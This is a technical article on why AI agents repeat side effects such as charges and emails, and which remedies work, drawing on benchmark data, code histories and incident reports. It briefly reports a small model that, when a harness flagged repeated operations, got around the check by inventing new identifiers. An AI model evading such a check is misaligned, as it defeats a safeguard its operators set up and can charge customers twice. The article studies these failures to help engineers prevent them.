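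If a node runs a second agent and that agent pauses, both agents go back to the beginning of their current nodes. Vadim's *Durable Execution in LangGraph* quotes documentation saying that model calls run again too, so a customer's second email might differ from the first.

LangChain warns developers about this and tells them to put side effects after the pause or in a separate node. It also recommends wrapping side effects in *tasks*, units of work whose results LangGraph can save. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that splitting nodes "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime" and asks for a supported way to detect a resume. The developer had found an internal flag for this, but it also switches on during ordinary retries.

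The wait for an approval can outlast an idempotency key. LangGraph waits indefinitely for an answer, but Stripe guarantees to keep a key for only 24 hours. If a node charges a card on Friday and then waits until Monday for approval, rerunning the node could charge the card again, even with the same key.

After a restart, OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people use through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, prompts the model again. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, its central program, the gateway, sends each interrupted session a system message that a restart interrupted the agent's last turn and that the agent should continue from the transcript.

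What the agent repeats after a restart depends on the transcript and the model. If the transcript ends with a tool call and no reply, the model is in much the same position as after a timeout. If the gateway crashed before saving the call, the model has no sign that it sent anything.

To avoid interrupting active work, OpenClaw's gateway waits up to five minutes for it to finish before a planned restart. If a restart still interrupts a turn, the gateway checks whether it can safely continue from the end of the transcript. It may retry the recovery up to three times, but it uses the same identifier each time so that one recovery can't start twice. The identifier covers the whole recovery, so it doesn't stop the model from repeating a call after the session resumes.

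If the transcript isn't safe to continue from, OpenClaw posts a notice asking the user to resend the last request. In its Code Mode, the gateway automatically reconstructs only read-only work, and the user gets this notice for anything with side effects. But the user may not know whether the original request already sent an email, for example, and resending it without checking could send the email twice.

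### Runs that nobody intended

An agent can also do a whole job twice because the message that triggered it arrives twice. Many agents start work when they receive a *webhook*, an automatic message from another service about an event such as a new order. The sender may resend the webhook if it gets no confirmation.

Systems that pass messages between programs have the same problem after a restart. Red Hat's *Durable Message State After Restart* explains that the company's message broker can't determine whether the messages it recovers had already reached their receivers, so it marks them all as "redelivered". The document advises treating the mark only as a suggestion. An agent that ignored every marked message would skip some orders it had never received.

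Keeping a list of handled events is more reliable, as long as the list survives a restart. OpenClaw keeps one in memory to stop a redelivered message from starting a second run, but a crash would erase it. GitLab's *GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w* (2026), a security advisory from March, describes this kind of flaw in OpenClaw's connection to the chat service Nextcloud Talk. After a restart, the gateway could process the same webhook again because it had no lasting record of the first delivery. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-28449* (2026), an attacker could also capture a valid webhook and resend it deliberately. The flaw affected OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.25.

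OpenClaw's *Durable channel ingress* describes a more durable design. Where the chat service allows it, the gateway saves an incoming event to disk before confirming receipt. After handling the event, it keeps a marker so that it can reject later copies. These markers usually expire after 30 days, but those for text messages expire after 24 hours and those for iMessage after about four hours. A Telegram message can reappear under a new update number, so OpenClaw uses the chat and message numbers to detect copies instead.

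Even with this design, the gateway can repeat a command if it crashes after carrying out the command but before saving the marker. OpenClaw offers developers a helper that saves a separate record of each side effect, but according to its documentation, a crash between the effect and that record can also cause a repeat.

Two workers can also take the same event without any redelivery. If two copies of a program check a queue at the same moment, both may find the same new order and start an agent. The usual protection is a *claim*, a lock on the event that only one worker can hold at a time. Claims generally need a time limit, because otherwise a crashed worker could block the order forever. But a slow worker can lose its claim while its agent is still working, and another worker then starts the same job.

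Even without a repeated event, a scheduled session may redo the work of earlier sessions if it finds no record of them, as Patrick's agent did with its 12 emails. A crash can also lead to repeated work. OpenClaw leaves an interrupted scheduled job to the next scheduled run instead of resuming the session. If the interrupted session had already emailed a report but hadn't recorded doing so, the next one might send it again.

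### OpenClaw's repeated messages

OpenClaw's public code history confirms that restarts could send messages twice. It is stronger evidence than most published anecdotes because it shows both the fault and the repair, but it doesn't show how many people received duplicates. The faults concern chat messages, not payments. *OpenClaw Silent Message Loss / Replay* (2026), a third-party troubleshooting guide, lists replies "re-sent after restart" among the symptoms and points to an issue in which stopping a run didn't always prevent its reply from being sent again.

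One cause was a crash after the agent system had acted but before it had recorded the action. OpenClaw's gateway stored each outgoing message as a file and deleted the file after sending the message. If the gateway crashed after sending a message but before deleting its file, it found the file at the next startup and sent the message again. After version 2026.3.2, the change *fix(outbound): prevent replay after ack crash windows* made the gateway rename the file to mark the message as delivered before deleting it.

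The code suggests that this change helped only a little, although the changelog presents it as a cure. If the gateway crashes after sending the message but before renaming the file, the file still looks unsent and the message goes out again. The new tests simulate a crash after the renaming, when the message would no longer be resent.

OpenClaw's *fix(cron): prevent duplicate proactive delivery on transient retry* describes a different fault in scheduled messages. When a send appeared to fail, the gateway retried after 5, 10 and 20 seconds. Sometimes the first attempt succeeded late, but its failed entry stayed in a queue of messages to resend, so the next restart delivered the message again.

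The fix keeps these messages out of that queue. This prevents the later duplicate, but a crash before the send can now lose the message because the queue has no copy. An earlier draft of the fix kept the first attempt in the queue to avoid this loss. The fix also leaves the short retries in place. One test checks that the gateway sends the message again after a "gateway timeout", even though the first attempt may have gone through.

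Reports continued after these changes, including an OpenClaw bug report about "intermittent duplicate message delivery" in version 2026.4.24, though the duplication may have had another cause.

By August, OpenClaw had changed how it handles uncertain sends. According to the *v2026.8.1* release notes, when a send times out without a confirmed result, the gateway records the outcome as uncertain and can warn the user at the next contact "rather than creating a likely duplicate." The user may then have to check whether the message arrived. The release also fixed bugs that resent successful messages after a restart and repeated attachments after a network failure, so the project was still finding duplicates months after the earlier repairs. Another fix removed warnings about uncertain deliveries that had succeeded.

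According to OpenClaw's *Delivery failures*, the same caution applies to manual retries. An operator can resubmit a failed message only if OpenClaw has classified the failure as happening before any side effect. The retry command rejects ambiguous cases.

Restoring a backup can remove some of this protection. OpenClaw's database snapshots leave out both the messages waiting to be sent and the receipts for completed deliveries, and the documentation warns that restoring one is "not an exactly-once delivery continuation". The restored gateway can't resend messages from its queue, because the queue is empty. But if another part of the system requests one of those deliveries again, the gateway has no receipt showing that the message was already delivered.

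## How do these failures differ from retry bugs in ordinary software?

AI agents sometimes produce duplicates for the same reasons ordinary software does. OpenClaw sent some messages twice because of ordinary program faults, such as a crash between sending a message and deleting its file. Programs without language models have made similar mistakes for decades, and some have charged customers repeatedly.

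### Repeated charges without an agent

On July 18, 2013, Twilio, which provides phone calls and text messages for other companies' software, repeatedly charged some customers' cards. Twilio's *Billing Incident Post-Mortem* explains the cause. Customers keep a balance with Twilio and can let it charge their card automatically to top up that balance.

That night, a network fault overloaded the database that held the balances. Engineers restarted it, but it loaded the wrong configuration and came back read-only, with every balance reset to zero. If a customer then sent a one-cent text message, the billing system charged their card but couldn't record the payment. The balance was still zero at the next message, so the system charged the card again.

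Monitoring detected the problem 46 minutes after the restart, and engineers shut the billing system down 42 minutes later. The fault came back when they turned the system on again around noon. The fault affected 1.4% of Twilio's customers, though some only had a payment missing from their balance. Twilio refunded the wrong charges by the following afternoon. It doesn't disclose how many there were, but its account is more detailed than any of the published stories about agents paying twice.

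Twilio's billing system had lost its record of a finished payment; the cause wasn't a retry after a timeout. Compaction can cause the same loss in an agent, but this type of failure is older than language models. Twilio's software, however, followed a fixed rule that its engineers could change. They announced safeguards to stop the system from charging a card when it can't read or update the balance.

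### The ordinary retry loop

The more familiar bug is in a *retry loop*, a few lines of code that resend a request after an error. A billing program might send the $120 charge, wait 30 seconds for a reply, and try up to three more times, pausing longer before each attempt. A programmer has chosen in advance which errors trigger a retry, how many attempts to make and how long to pause. If the charge goes through but the reply is lost, the program charges the card again, and it does this to every customer in the same situation.

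AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives the standard advice for such loops, which is to increase the pauses between attempts, vary them randomly so that many programs don't retry at once, and limit the number of attempts. It describes calls with side effects as unsafe to retry unless the service makes them idempotent. According to Leach, Stripe's Ruby library follows this advice and automatically retries failed requests with an idempotency key.

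The key works because the program keeps the original request and its key in memory and resends both. In a typical bug, the program creates the key inside the retry loop, so each attempt gets a new one. A programmer who finds this mistake can fix it for every later charge by moving one line of code.

### Comparing the two

| | Fixed retry code | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to retry? | A programmer, in advance | The model, after each error, and sometimes the harness as well |
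| Is the repeated request identical? | Yes, if the program saved it | Not always, because the model writes it again |
| Is the caller's memory reliable? | Usually, unless a crash or fault destroys it | Less so, because compaction can drop or change details in normal operation |
| Does wording change behavior? | Rarely, since most code reads only the error's type | Yes |
| Can engineers reproduce the failure? | Usually, except for faults that depend on timing | Often, but not on every run |

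A programmer can read a retry loop and count its attempts, but can't read a model's decision to retry before the error occurs. That decision can depend on details a retry loop would ignore. In the RetryBench test, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions or 10 of 40, depending on how the prompt described a second, useless key.

This also affects repairs. Twilio's engineers could prevent any charge when the balance was unavailable, but an instruction to a model only makes a duplicate less likely. In LIMBO, the "exactly once" sentence cut the weaker models' duplicate rate from 51% to 29%.

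The difference in reproducibility is smaller than it may seem. Li ran 868 of LIMBO's episodes twice under identical conditions, and in 96% of them the two runs agreed on whether a duplicate occurred. Ordinary bugs that depend on timing can be hard to reproduce too, because they may occur only under heavy load.

An agent's failure is harder to reproduce months later than an ordinary program's, because a company can keep old versions of its own program but usually not of a model that another company runs. Liu and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models changed even during their two days of experiments, because OpenAI's replies didn't identify the system behind each model name.

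### When the model rewrites the request

Some software computes the idempotency key from the request with a *hash function*, which turns text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one character gives a different one. This works for a retry loop because the loop sends the same text each time.

Suppose the billing agent's first request has the amount "120.00" and the note "Invoice 4471". After the timeout, the model writes the call again with the amount "120" and the note "Payment for invoice 4471". Either change alone would produce a new key, so the payment service cannot recognize the second request as a repeat, and the customer pays $240.

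tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* argues that the usual design rests on an unwritten assumption: "the caller repeats its request byte-for-byte." The post gives no measurements, but Li's recorded episodes contain a small example. Claude Opus 5.5 listed LinkedIn's recent posts twice, giving the platform before the number of posts the first time and after it the second time. This was harmless because the call only looked something up, but a hash of the raw text would have differed. Software can sort the fields and standardize the numbers before it computes a key, but a reworded note is harder to correct.

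Hashing the request can also block a legitimate payment. If a shop owes a customer two separate $20 refunds, the two requests may be identical and get the same key, so the service never pays the second.

Mansoor and colleagues compute the key by hashing the agent's name, the type of action, its details and the time rounded to a fixed period. A genuine repeat in a later period gets its own key. But if the software recomputes the key for each attempt, a retry that falls into the next period also gets a new key. With five-minute periods and a retry 30 seconds after the first attempt, this would happen about 10% of the time. AWS warns against using timestamps as keys for other reasons, including clocks that disagree and two programs that use the same timestamp.

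An engineer at Amazon Advertising proposes a different key in Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026). The key combines the step in the agent's plan, the tool, a hash of the request's details, and an identifier for that run of the step. It protects against the failure he describes, in which the software around the agent repeats a call that timed out. It would not protect against a model that rewrites the details, because the hash would change.

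tianpan.co's post avoids this by leaving the details out, so the key depends only on the run, the step and the tool. The model can then reword the note without changing the key. But if an agent forgets that it has sent an email and plans the same email again as a new step, the second email gets a new key. The post acknowledges that an agent can reach the same action by two routes.

A fixed key can also cause trouble when the request changes. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, a request to start servers that reuses a key with different details either succeeds without doing anything more or fails with a mismatch error. Neither outcome creates a duplicate, but a model might respond to the mismatch error by retrying with a new key, and that retry would go through as a new order.

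### How often agents changed their keys

Li's data suggest that agents omit the first key far more often than they change it. In a version of LIMBO where every write accepted a key, he counted 490 repeats of writes still in progress.

| Key on the repeated request | Repeats | Share that caused a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Same key as the first attempt | 432 | 0% |
| First attempt had no key | 56 | 68% |
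| New key for the retry | 2 | 100% |

If the agent adds a key only on the second attempt, the service can't match that attempt to the first, so the key doesn't prevent a duplicate. In one of the two cases with a new key, the model had added "-retry1" to the old key, which turned the retry into a new order.

The models wrote these keys themselves, and the keys often had an advantage over a hash. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 used the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon", which combines the product, version, action and platform. Because such a key describes what the model is trying to do, the model can write the same key again even if it rewrites the rest of the request.

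These results make tianpan.co's concern look less serious for short tasks, but they don't measure how often models reword a request. The agents could also still see their first attempt, including its key, whereas after a compaction or a crash a model might have to invent the key again. Weaker models are more likely to leave the key out. In LIMBO's standard version, when a write accepted keys, they attached a key in 85% of episodes with a hidden completed write, compared with 98% for the frontier models.

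### Up to sixteen requests for one invoice

An agent adds a layer of retries to software that may already have several. Suppose the billing agent uses a client library (ready-made code for contacting a service) that tries each request up to four times. The agent framework runs a failed step a second time, and the model calls the tool again if the step still fails. The number of requests can reach

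4 × 2 × 2 = 16

If the payment service carries out all of them, the customer pays $1,920 instead of $120.

This worst case is unlikely if replies go missing at random. With a 10% chance of losing each reply, the library would use up its four attempts only once in 10,000 calls. But failures often have a common cause. If the service takes 40 seconds to answer and the library waits only 30, all sixteen requests time out and all sixteen charges can still go through.

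A key prevents duplicates only among the attempts that share it, so the result depends on which layer creates the key.

| When the software creates a key | Different keys | Most the customer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | $1,920 |
| Each time the framework uses the library | 4 | $480 |
| Each time the model calls the tool | 2 | $240 |
| Once for the invoice | 1 | $120 |

Stacked retries were a known problem before agents. In an AWS example, a request passes through five layers of services that each try three times, multiplying the load on the database at the bottom by 243. AWS is concerned with overload rather than duplicates, and generally recommends retrying in only one layer. This is harder with an agent. Developers can turn off retries in the library and the framework, but tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* points out that no such setting controls the model's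 decision to call a tool again.

A model can't prevent duplicates that a lower layer creates without reporting them. If only the first reply is lost, the library sends the charge again and gets a confirmation. The model receives one success result, although the customer has paid $240.

Li tested this by adding hidden retries to LIMBO, so that the software repeated each failed call up to three times before showing the model an error. *Exactly-once success*, where the agent finishes the task and no required side effect happens more than once, fell from 72% to 50% of the episodes with a fault. Hidden retries also narrowed the gap between the four models tested, whose rates ranged from 59% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash to 79% for GPT-6 Sol without them and from 48% to 51% with them.

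The hidden retries looked like an improvement by other measures. The agents still finished nearly all their tasks, made fewer tool calls, and took 0.7 simulated minutes per episode instead of 1.7. A developer who tracked only speed and task completion would probably have kept the retries.

### A duplicate message in a coding agent

Some duplicates in agent products involve no decision by a model. After Mux, a coding agent from Coder, compacts a conversation, it automatically sends the model a message to continue. In October 2025, users sometimes saw Mux send this message twice.

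The cause was a *race*, a bug that depends on the order in which events arrive. According to ammar-agent (2025), the record of a fix in mux's public code, the program could receive more than one signal that a single compaction had finished, for example after reconnecting. It then created two summaries with different identifiers. An earlier fix had limited mux to one "continue" message per summary, so two summaries still produced two messages.

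The new fix uses the original compaction request's identifier, which stays the same however many summaries result. Mux's programmers had made the same mistake as someone who creates a new idempotency key for each attempt. The model hadn't misread or forgotten anything, and a better model would have received the same two messages. The record doesn't show whether the second message led the agent to repeat any work.

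### What agents can do that a retry loop can't

An agent can respond to an error in ways that its developers didn't plan. A simple retry loop repeats a charge whether or not the first one went through. The frontier models in LIMBO usually checked whether the first charge had gone through, and when they had no way to check, they usually asked the operator. Developers can program such a check, but they have to specify which lookup to use for each action, while the models chose the lookup based on the tools' descriptions.

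An agent's ability to rewrite requests can defeat a hashed key, but it also helps the agent recover from some errors. In one of LIMBO's faults, the service has renamed a field and rejects any request that uses the old name. A retry loop would send the same invalid request until it ran out of attempts, while a model can read the error and correct the field. Across this fault and others with a clear error message, such as a rate limit, agents caused duplicates in only 0.4% of episodes.

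### An old problem or a new one?

Some engineers regard agents' duplicates as an old fault in the interface between programs. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent*, which opens with an unsourced story of one return that led to three refunds, calls them a problem of the tool contract, "not a model problem". On this view, a model is like any other caller in that it can't tell after a timeout whether its request succeeded, so the service must make repeats harmless. This remedy is older than today's agents. In 2021, AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* announced a guide by AWS engineer Malcolm Featonby to making retries safe with idempotent interfaces.

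The Amazon Advertising engineer reaches a similar conclusion from his own work. He writes that he has lost more time to repeated tool calls than to wrong answers from the model, and that in a typical case "The prompt was fine." He gives no count, but his explanation is consistent with the hidden retries in Li's experiment.

*Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself*, on the same site as the post about refunds, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the old remedies assume a caller that repeats itself exactly, and that a language model is not such a caller. In support, it cites unnamed "industry reports" that agents retry 15 to 30% of calls, and infers that about one call in four could be duplicated. That doesn't follow even if the reports are right, because the retried calls include some that the service rejected as invalid, which had no effect to duplicate.

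Li's Shapley decomposition offers a way to test the two positions. Suppose someone had to guess whether an episode ended in a duplicate, knowing the model, the tool contract and the type of fault. The method adds these three factors in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the guess. The table shows each factor's share of the total improvement. (The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

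| Factor | A read-back can settle what happened | A read-back can't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

The first column covers lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. Knowing which model was used helps a lot here, because the strongest models almost never duplicated a write and the weakest often did. Better models have therefore already fixed much of this part of the problem, so the interface is not the only thing that matters.

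The second column covers late commits and redelivered requests, which often led to duplicates even with frontier models. The interface view is largely right about these faults, because it is much more useful to know whether the service accepts an idempotency key than which model is running. Duplicates became rare when Li gave every write a key.

The 53% means that differences between models accounted for about half of what the three factors could explain, not that models caused 53% of the duplicates. The figure depends on which models Li included. In a separate experiment with only frontier models, the model's share in the first column fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%.

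The split into two columns was also exploratory, because Li added it after registering his study plan. His planned analysis combined all the faults and attributed 9% to the model, 36% to the contract and 56% to the type of fault. Another planned test gives more direct evidence that the contract matters. The odds of duplication were 6.4 times as high for non-idempotent writes with a delayed or missing read-back as for writes that were idempotent, accepted a key or could be read back immediately. A second statistical method put the figure at 2.9, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 6.0.

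The experiment with frontier models also compared harnesses. Li had predicted that the choice of harness would account for at least 10% of the explained variation, but it accounted for 3% where a read-back could reveal the outcome and 0% where it couldn't. The three production harnesses had duplicate rates of 27 to 30%, compared with 26% for the simple one.

This seems to conflict with the damage from hidden retries, which are also part of the software around the model. The likely explanation is that none of the harnesses Li compared repeated failed writes in this way, so they differed little in what matters most. His episodes also included no compaction or crashes, so the shares don't measure how much a harness contributes when it loses the record of a finished action or resumes from an old checkpoint. Its design probably matters more in those cases.

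## Which remedies reduce duplicates, and by how much?

A remedy can give the agent better evidence about the first attempt, as a good read-back does, or make a second attempt harmless, as an idempotency key does. Wang draws the same distinction.

In LIMBO, the broadest comparison, Li tested different remedies on four models, using the same tasks and faults. The table shows the share of faulted episodes that ended in exactly-once success. The remedies in the last two columns run in the harness.

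| Model | No remedy | Reliability rules | Reflection | Check before retry | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 77% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 67% | 58% | 62% | 76% |

### Instructions and reflection

The reliability rules were a short addition to the prompt. They required the agent not to treat a timeout or server error as proof of failure, to check before repeating an action, to allow for delays in the records and to reuse idempotency keys. They also barred it from ever repeating an irreversible action without confirming that the first attempt had no effect.

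These rules helped the weakest model, MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, which rose from 59% to 67% while its duplicate rate fell from 40% to 32%. The other three models changed by at most three points. They already checked after most errors, and most of their remaining duplicates came from late commits and redelivered requests, which advice can't help a model detect. The rules also raised average token use by about a fifth.

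Every task in this test already included the "exactly once" sentence, which alone had prevented many of the weaker models' duplicates. Advice might therefore prevent more duplicates when an agent has no instructions about repetition.

Reflection did not reduce duplicates for any of the four models. The duplicate rate rose by two or three percentage points for three of them, though changes this small could be chance. After each tool error, the harness asked the model to think step by step about "why it failed" and what to do next. That wording may be part of the problem, because it implies that an error means the action failed.

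### Checking before a retry

The largest reported reduction from checking comes from an August 2026 experiment by Mansoor and colleagues. They ran one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send a single welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice.

Half of the runs used the researchers' program, which checks before allowing a retry. It allowed one retry per action and attached idempotency keys. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, and each figure is based on 25 runs.

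| Fault level | Customer task, blind retry | Customer task, check first | Invoice task, blind retry | Invoice task, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

At the high level, the simulator made 35% of calls time out after sending them, and it also often delayed or truncated their effects. Two of the six reductions, those on the customer task at the low and medium levels, fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

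The comparison overstates the remedy's benefit because the other agents were prompted to retry a failed call without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The drop from 72% to 20% is therefore relative to deliberately careless agents, not to agents that choose their own next step.

Mansoor and colleagues also tested which part of the program mattered, in a separate experiment on the customer task at the medium fault level. Duplicates occurred in about 42% of runs when agents retried blindly, 28% when they checked first and retried if needed, and 20% when they checked but never retried. The agents that never retried also finished the task most often, in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for those that checked and retried.

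That result seems odd, since an agent that never retries can't recover from a real failure. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that each retry risks another fault. The simulated timeouts also occurred only after the request had gone out, so a retry was probably seldom necessary. With so few runs, the gap between the two checking methods may be due to chance, but the test showed no benefit from the retry.

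Li rebuilt the check-before-retry method in LIMBO, where the agents weren't told to retry blindly. The method made almost no difference to the frontier models, and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash gained only three points. Forcing a check helps mainly when the agent wouldn't have checked on its own.

### A guard in the harness

In addition to this check, Li's guard attaches keys where a service accepts them and checks again after slow records have had time to update. If nobody can verify a risky write, it blocks the repeat and suggests asking a person. It also tells the model when an outcome is unknown.

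The next table breaks duplicates down by cause, with the four models combined. The last two columns come from a version of LIMBO in which every write that isn't already idempotent accepts a key.

| What happened to the first request | No remedy | Guard | Keys on every write | Keys and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| It took effect but returned a 500 error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
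| It stopped halfway through a batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| It was still in progress | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| The transport delivered it twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

On ordinary services, the guard eliminated duplicates wherever a check could establish what had happened. This is why MAI-Code 1.1 Flash rose from 59% to 76%, level with the frontier models. The guard did not help with redelivered requests, because they produce no error to trigger it.

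Late commits caused duplicates more often with the guard, mainly because of GPT-6 Sol, whose duplicate rate for requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%. When an outcome was unknown, the guard added a note that it would verify before any identical retry. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of these episodes, down from 12% without it, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%.

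GPT-6 Sol had in effect relied on the guard's faster check instead of the operator, who could find out about a request still in progress. The guard's check could not detect such requests, and neither could the model's own lookups. Li recommends that a guard attach keys silently, or report that an outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it. He didn't test that change on GPT-6 Sol, but when he removed the note for the two models that the guard had helped most, their duplicate rate stayed at 36%.

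### Waiting for the first request

Agents in LIMBO that waited before retrying usually timed the wait from the error message and still caused duplicates. Li also tested a harness that times the wait from when it sent the original request. It holds back any identical request for a set time plus the published delay in the service's records, then checks them.

The results depend on how long requests can stay in progress. In one version of the test, every unfinished request took effect after 90 seconds, while in the other the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. The figures below cover late commits only, and the times are simulated minutes per episode.

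| Remedy | Success, 90-second delay | Average time | Success, variable delay | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | Not tested | |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
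| Keys and guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

With the fixed delay, waiting two minutes worked better than keys and added less than a minute to the average episode. Waiting is a good remedy for a service that guarantees to finish or drop every request within a short time.

With variable delays, longer waits bring diminishing returns. Li drew the delays so that the chance of a request finishing within t seconds is

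P(δ ≤ t) = ln(t / 40) / ln(7200 / 40)

Here δ is the delay, and 7,200 seconds is two hours. Doubling the wait adds ln 2 / ln 180, or about 13 percentage points, to the success rate, whether the wait goes from one minute to two or from half an hour to an hour. A different spread of delays would give different success rates.

### Keys on every write

Offering keys on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4% across the four models, with no other change to the agents or their instructions. The agents attached a key in 98% of faulted episodes. When Li repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol in three production harnesses and his simple one, the duplicate rate fell from 35–37% to 0% in all four. Using the guard together with keys on every write brought exactly-once success to 99% for the original four models.

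Li also proves that keys are sufficient in principle. An agent that resends a request with the same key until it gets a confirmation completes the action exactly once, whatever happened to the first attempt. This requires the service to act on each key at most once, return the original result for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

The agents fell short of this because they sometimes left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the retry. This went badly in a small experiment by Trofimov and Novikov, who restored 17 AppWorld runs to the point just after a program had failed partway and let gpt-oss-20b continue. The model had to label each operation with an identifier, and the harness returned the saved result if the model reused an identifier.

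The continuation caused harm in 6 of 17 runs without this system, in 5 with it, and in 7 when the researchers also blocked every attempt to bypass it. The model usually gave a repeated operation a new identifier. In one version of the test, the harness flagged repeats of finished work three times, and each time the model got around this by using a new identifier.

The results may differ from LIMBO's because the model is much smaller than those Li tested, or because these agents rewrite a whole program instead of repeating one call. Either way, a key that the harness creates and stores doesn't depend on the model reproducing it.

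### When the service removes duplicates

Sah and colleagues tested deduplication by the service in October 2026. Their benchmark, UndoBench, runs each workflow twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. This separates agents that can't recover from agents that couldn't do the task in the first place. The *conditional recovery rate* is

Σ CᵢFᵢ / Σ Cᵢ

Cᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds in the normal run of pair i, and Fᵢ is 1 if it succeeds in the faulted run. The *duplicate effect rate* is the share of all pairs in which the faulted run committed at least one extra change, so a run with three extra charges counts the same as a run with one.

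In the main study, the agents' software attached keys to every write, but the services recognized them in only three of the twelve workflows. Duplicates fell from 53% of trials to 45%. Sah and colleagues then made the services recognize keys in all twelve workflows and ran 960 trials with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. None produced a duplicate, and the recovery rate was 97%, compared with 33% when only some services recognized keys.

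In 21 trials, the agent completed the normal run but still failed the faulted one. In 17 of these, the hosted model returned an error or an invalid reply before making any call. In the other four, the service suppressed the duplicate, but the agent failed at a later step.

These results apply to lost acknowledgements, where the first attempt has always taken effect, so an agent that doesn't retry gets a perfect score. Sah and colleagues tested checking before a retry. In seven of their twelve workflows, the agent's software couldn't see whether the action had happened, so it didn't retry, and it scored 100% on all seven. If the request had never arrived, not retrying would have left the work undone.

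Sah and colleagues also interrupted four workflows in the middle of a change, such as a database migration. With keys attached, agents recovered in none of 315 trials and caused duplicates in 82% of all trials. Checking first raised recovery to 26%, but every recovery came from one workflow, whose software could detect the partial change and continue from it. None of the four services tracked keys, so this wasn't a fair test of keys. In LIMBO, where a repeated key resumed an interrupted batch at the right place, duplicates from half-finished batches disappeared.

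Wang reached a similar result by changing only the tools' interface. In 72 matched pairs across three models, an interface with clearer guarantees about side effects cut duplicates after a lost reply by 57 percentage points (95% interval 38 to 76). The guarantees can include idempotency and conditions on when a write may proceed, so the reduction can't be attributed to idempotency keys alone.

### Compaction and records outside the context

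None of these experiments tested duplicates after compaction, and most of the remedies would be poorly suited to preventing them. After a compaction, there may be no error to trigger a check or a guard. A key helps only if the agent or its harness can produce the same key again. The reliability rules don't help an agent that has forgotten sending an email and plans to send it, because the agent doesn't know it is repeating anything.

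The more direct remedy is for the harness to record finished actions in a file or database that compaction can't change. *Context Compaction Theory* gives a reason to prefer this to a better summary. The harness has to write the summary before it's clear what the agent will later need, so it has no way to identify which of a hundred confirmations will matter.

The closest test is in *DeLoop* (2026), a study of agents that get stuck repeating calls. Summarizing the context raised the rate of such loops from 33% to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 41% to 47% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. These figures cover tasks in which summarizing took place, with one run per setting.

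*DeLoop* also tests a blocker that refuses an exact repeat and returns the earlier result with a warning. The loop rate was 46.7% when refused calls were included and 5.7% when only the calls that ran were counted. The agents still proposed repeats, but the blocker stopped most of them from running, which is what matters for a charge or an email. However, the study counts repeated calls of any kind rather than repeated side effects, and a reworded email would get past this blocker.

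A record of past actions can also make an agent less likely to propose repeating them. In *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026), the harness tracked which files a coding agent had viewed and which edits it had made. Across 500 tasks, unnecessary rereading fell by 24% with GPT-5 mini and by 35% with MiniMax M2.5. Rereading a file is harmless, so this is only indirect evidence about duplicate emails and payments.

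*SkillHorizon* (2026) suggests that agents can partly make up for what compaction removes. Work that relied on earlier outputs passed its first check 84.5% of the time when those outputs were still in the context and 77.2% when they were gone. Later attempts narrowed the gap to about two points, with twice as many additional checks. The study doesn't count duplicates.

In the example of the 40 customers, a record outside the context should prevent the five extra emails. Before sending to customer 21, the harness would find an entry with the earlier message's ID and refuse to send it again. The record should also help after a restart, unless restoring the checkpoint erases it, a danger that *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes. In Wang's tests, agents whose software lost its working state recovered in all 72 matched pairs when a durable copy existed and in none when it didn't.

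But if the reply to a charge is lost, the harness can only record the outcome as unknown. The harness or a person still has to look it up, as Xu's harness did after a crash. Sah and colleagues tested a local journal of calls that had no way to query the service. It fell back on ordinary retries, and duplicates occurred in 52% of trials, compared with 53% without the journal. A record on the agent's side also can't stop the transport from delivering a request twice.

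### Legitimate repeats

A system that blocks repeats can also block an order that someone meant to place twice, such as an office's morning and afternoon orders for the same printer cartridge.

Trofimov and Novikov used recorded AppWorld runs to estimate what would have happened if the harness had blocked every write that matched an earlier successful one. This rule would have blocked every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly they compared the details.

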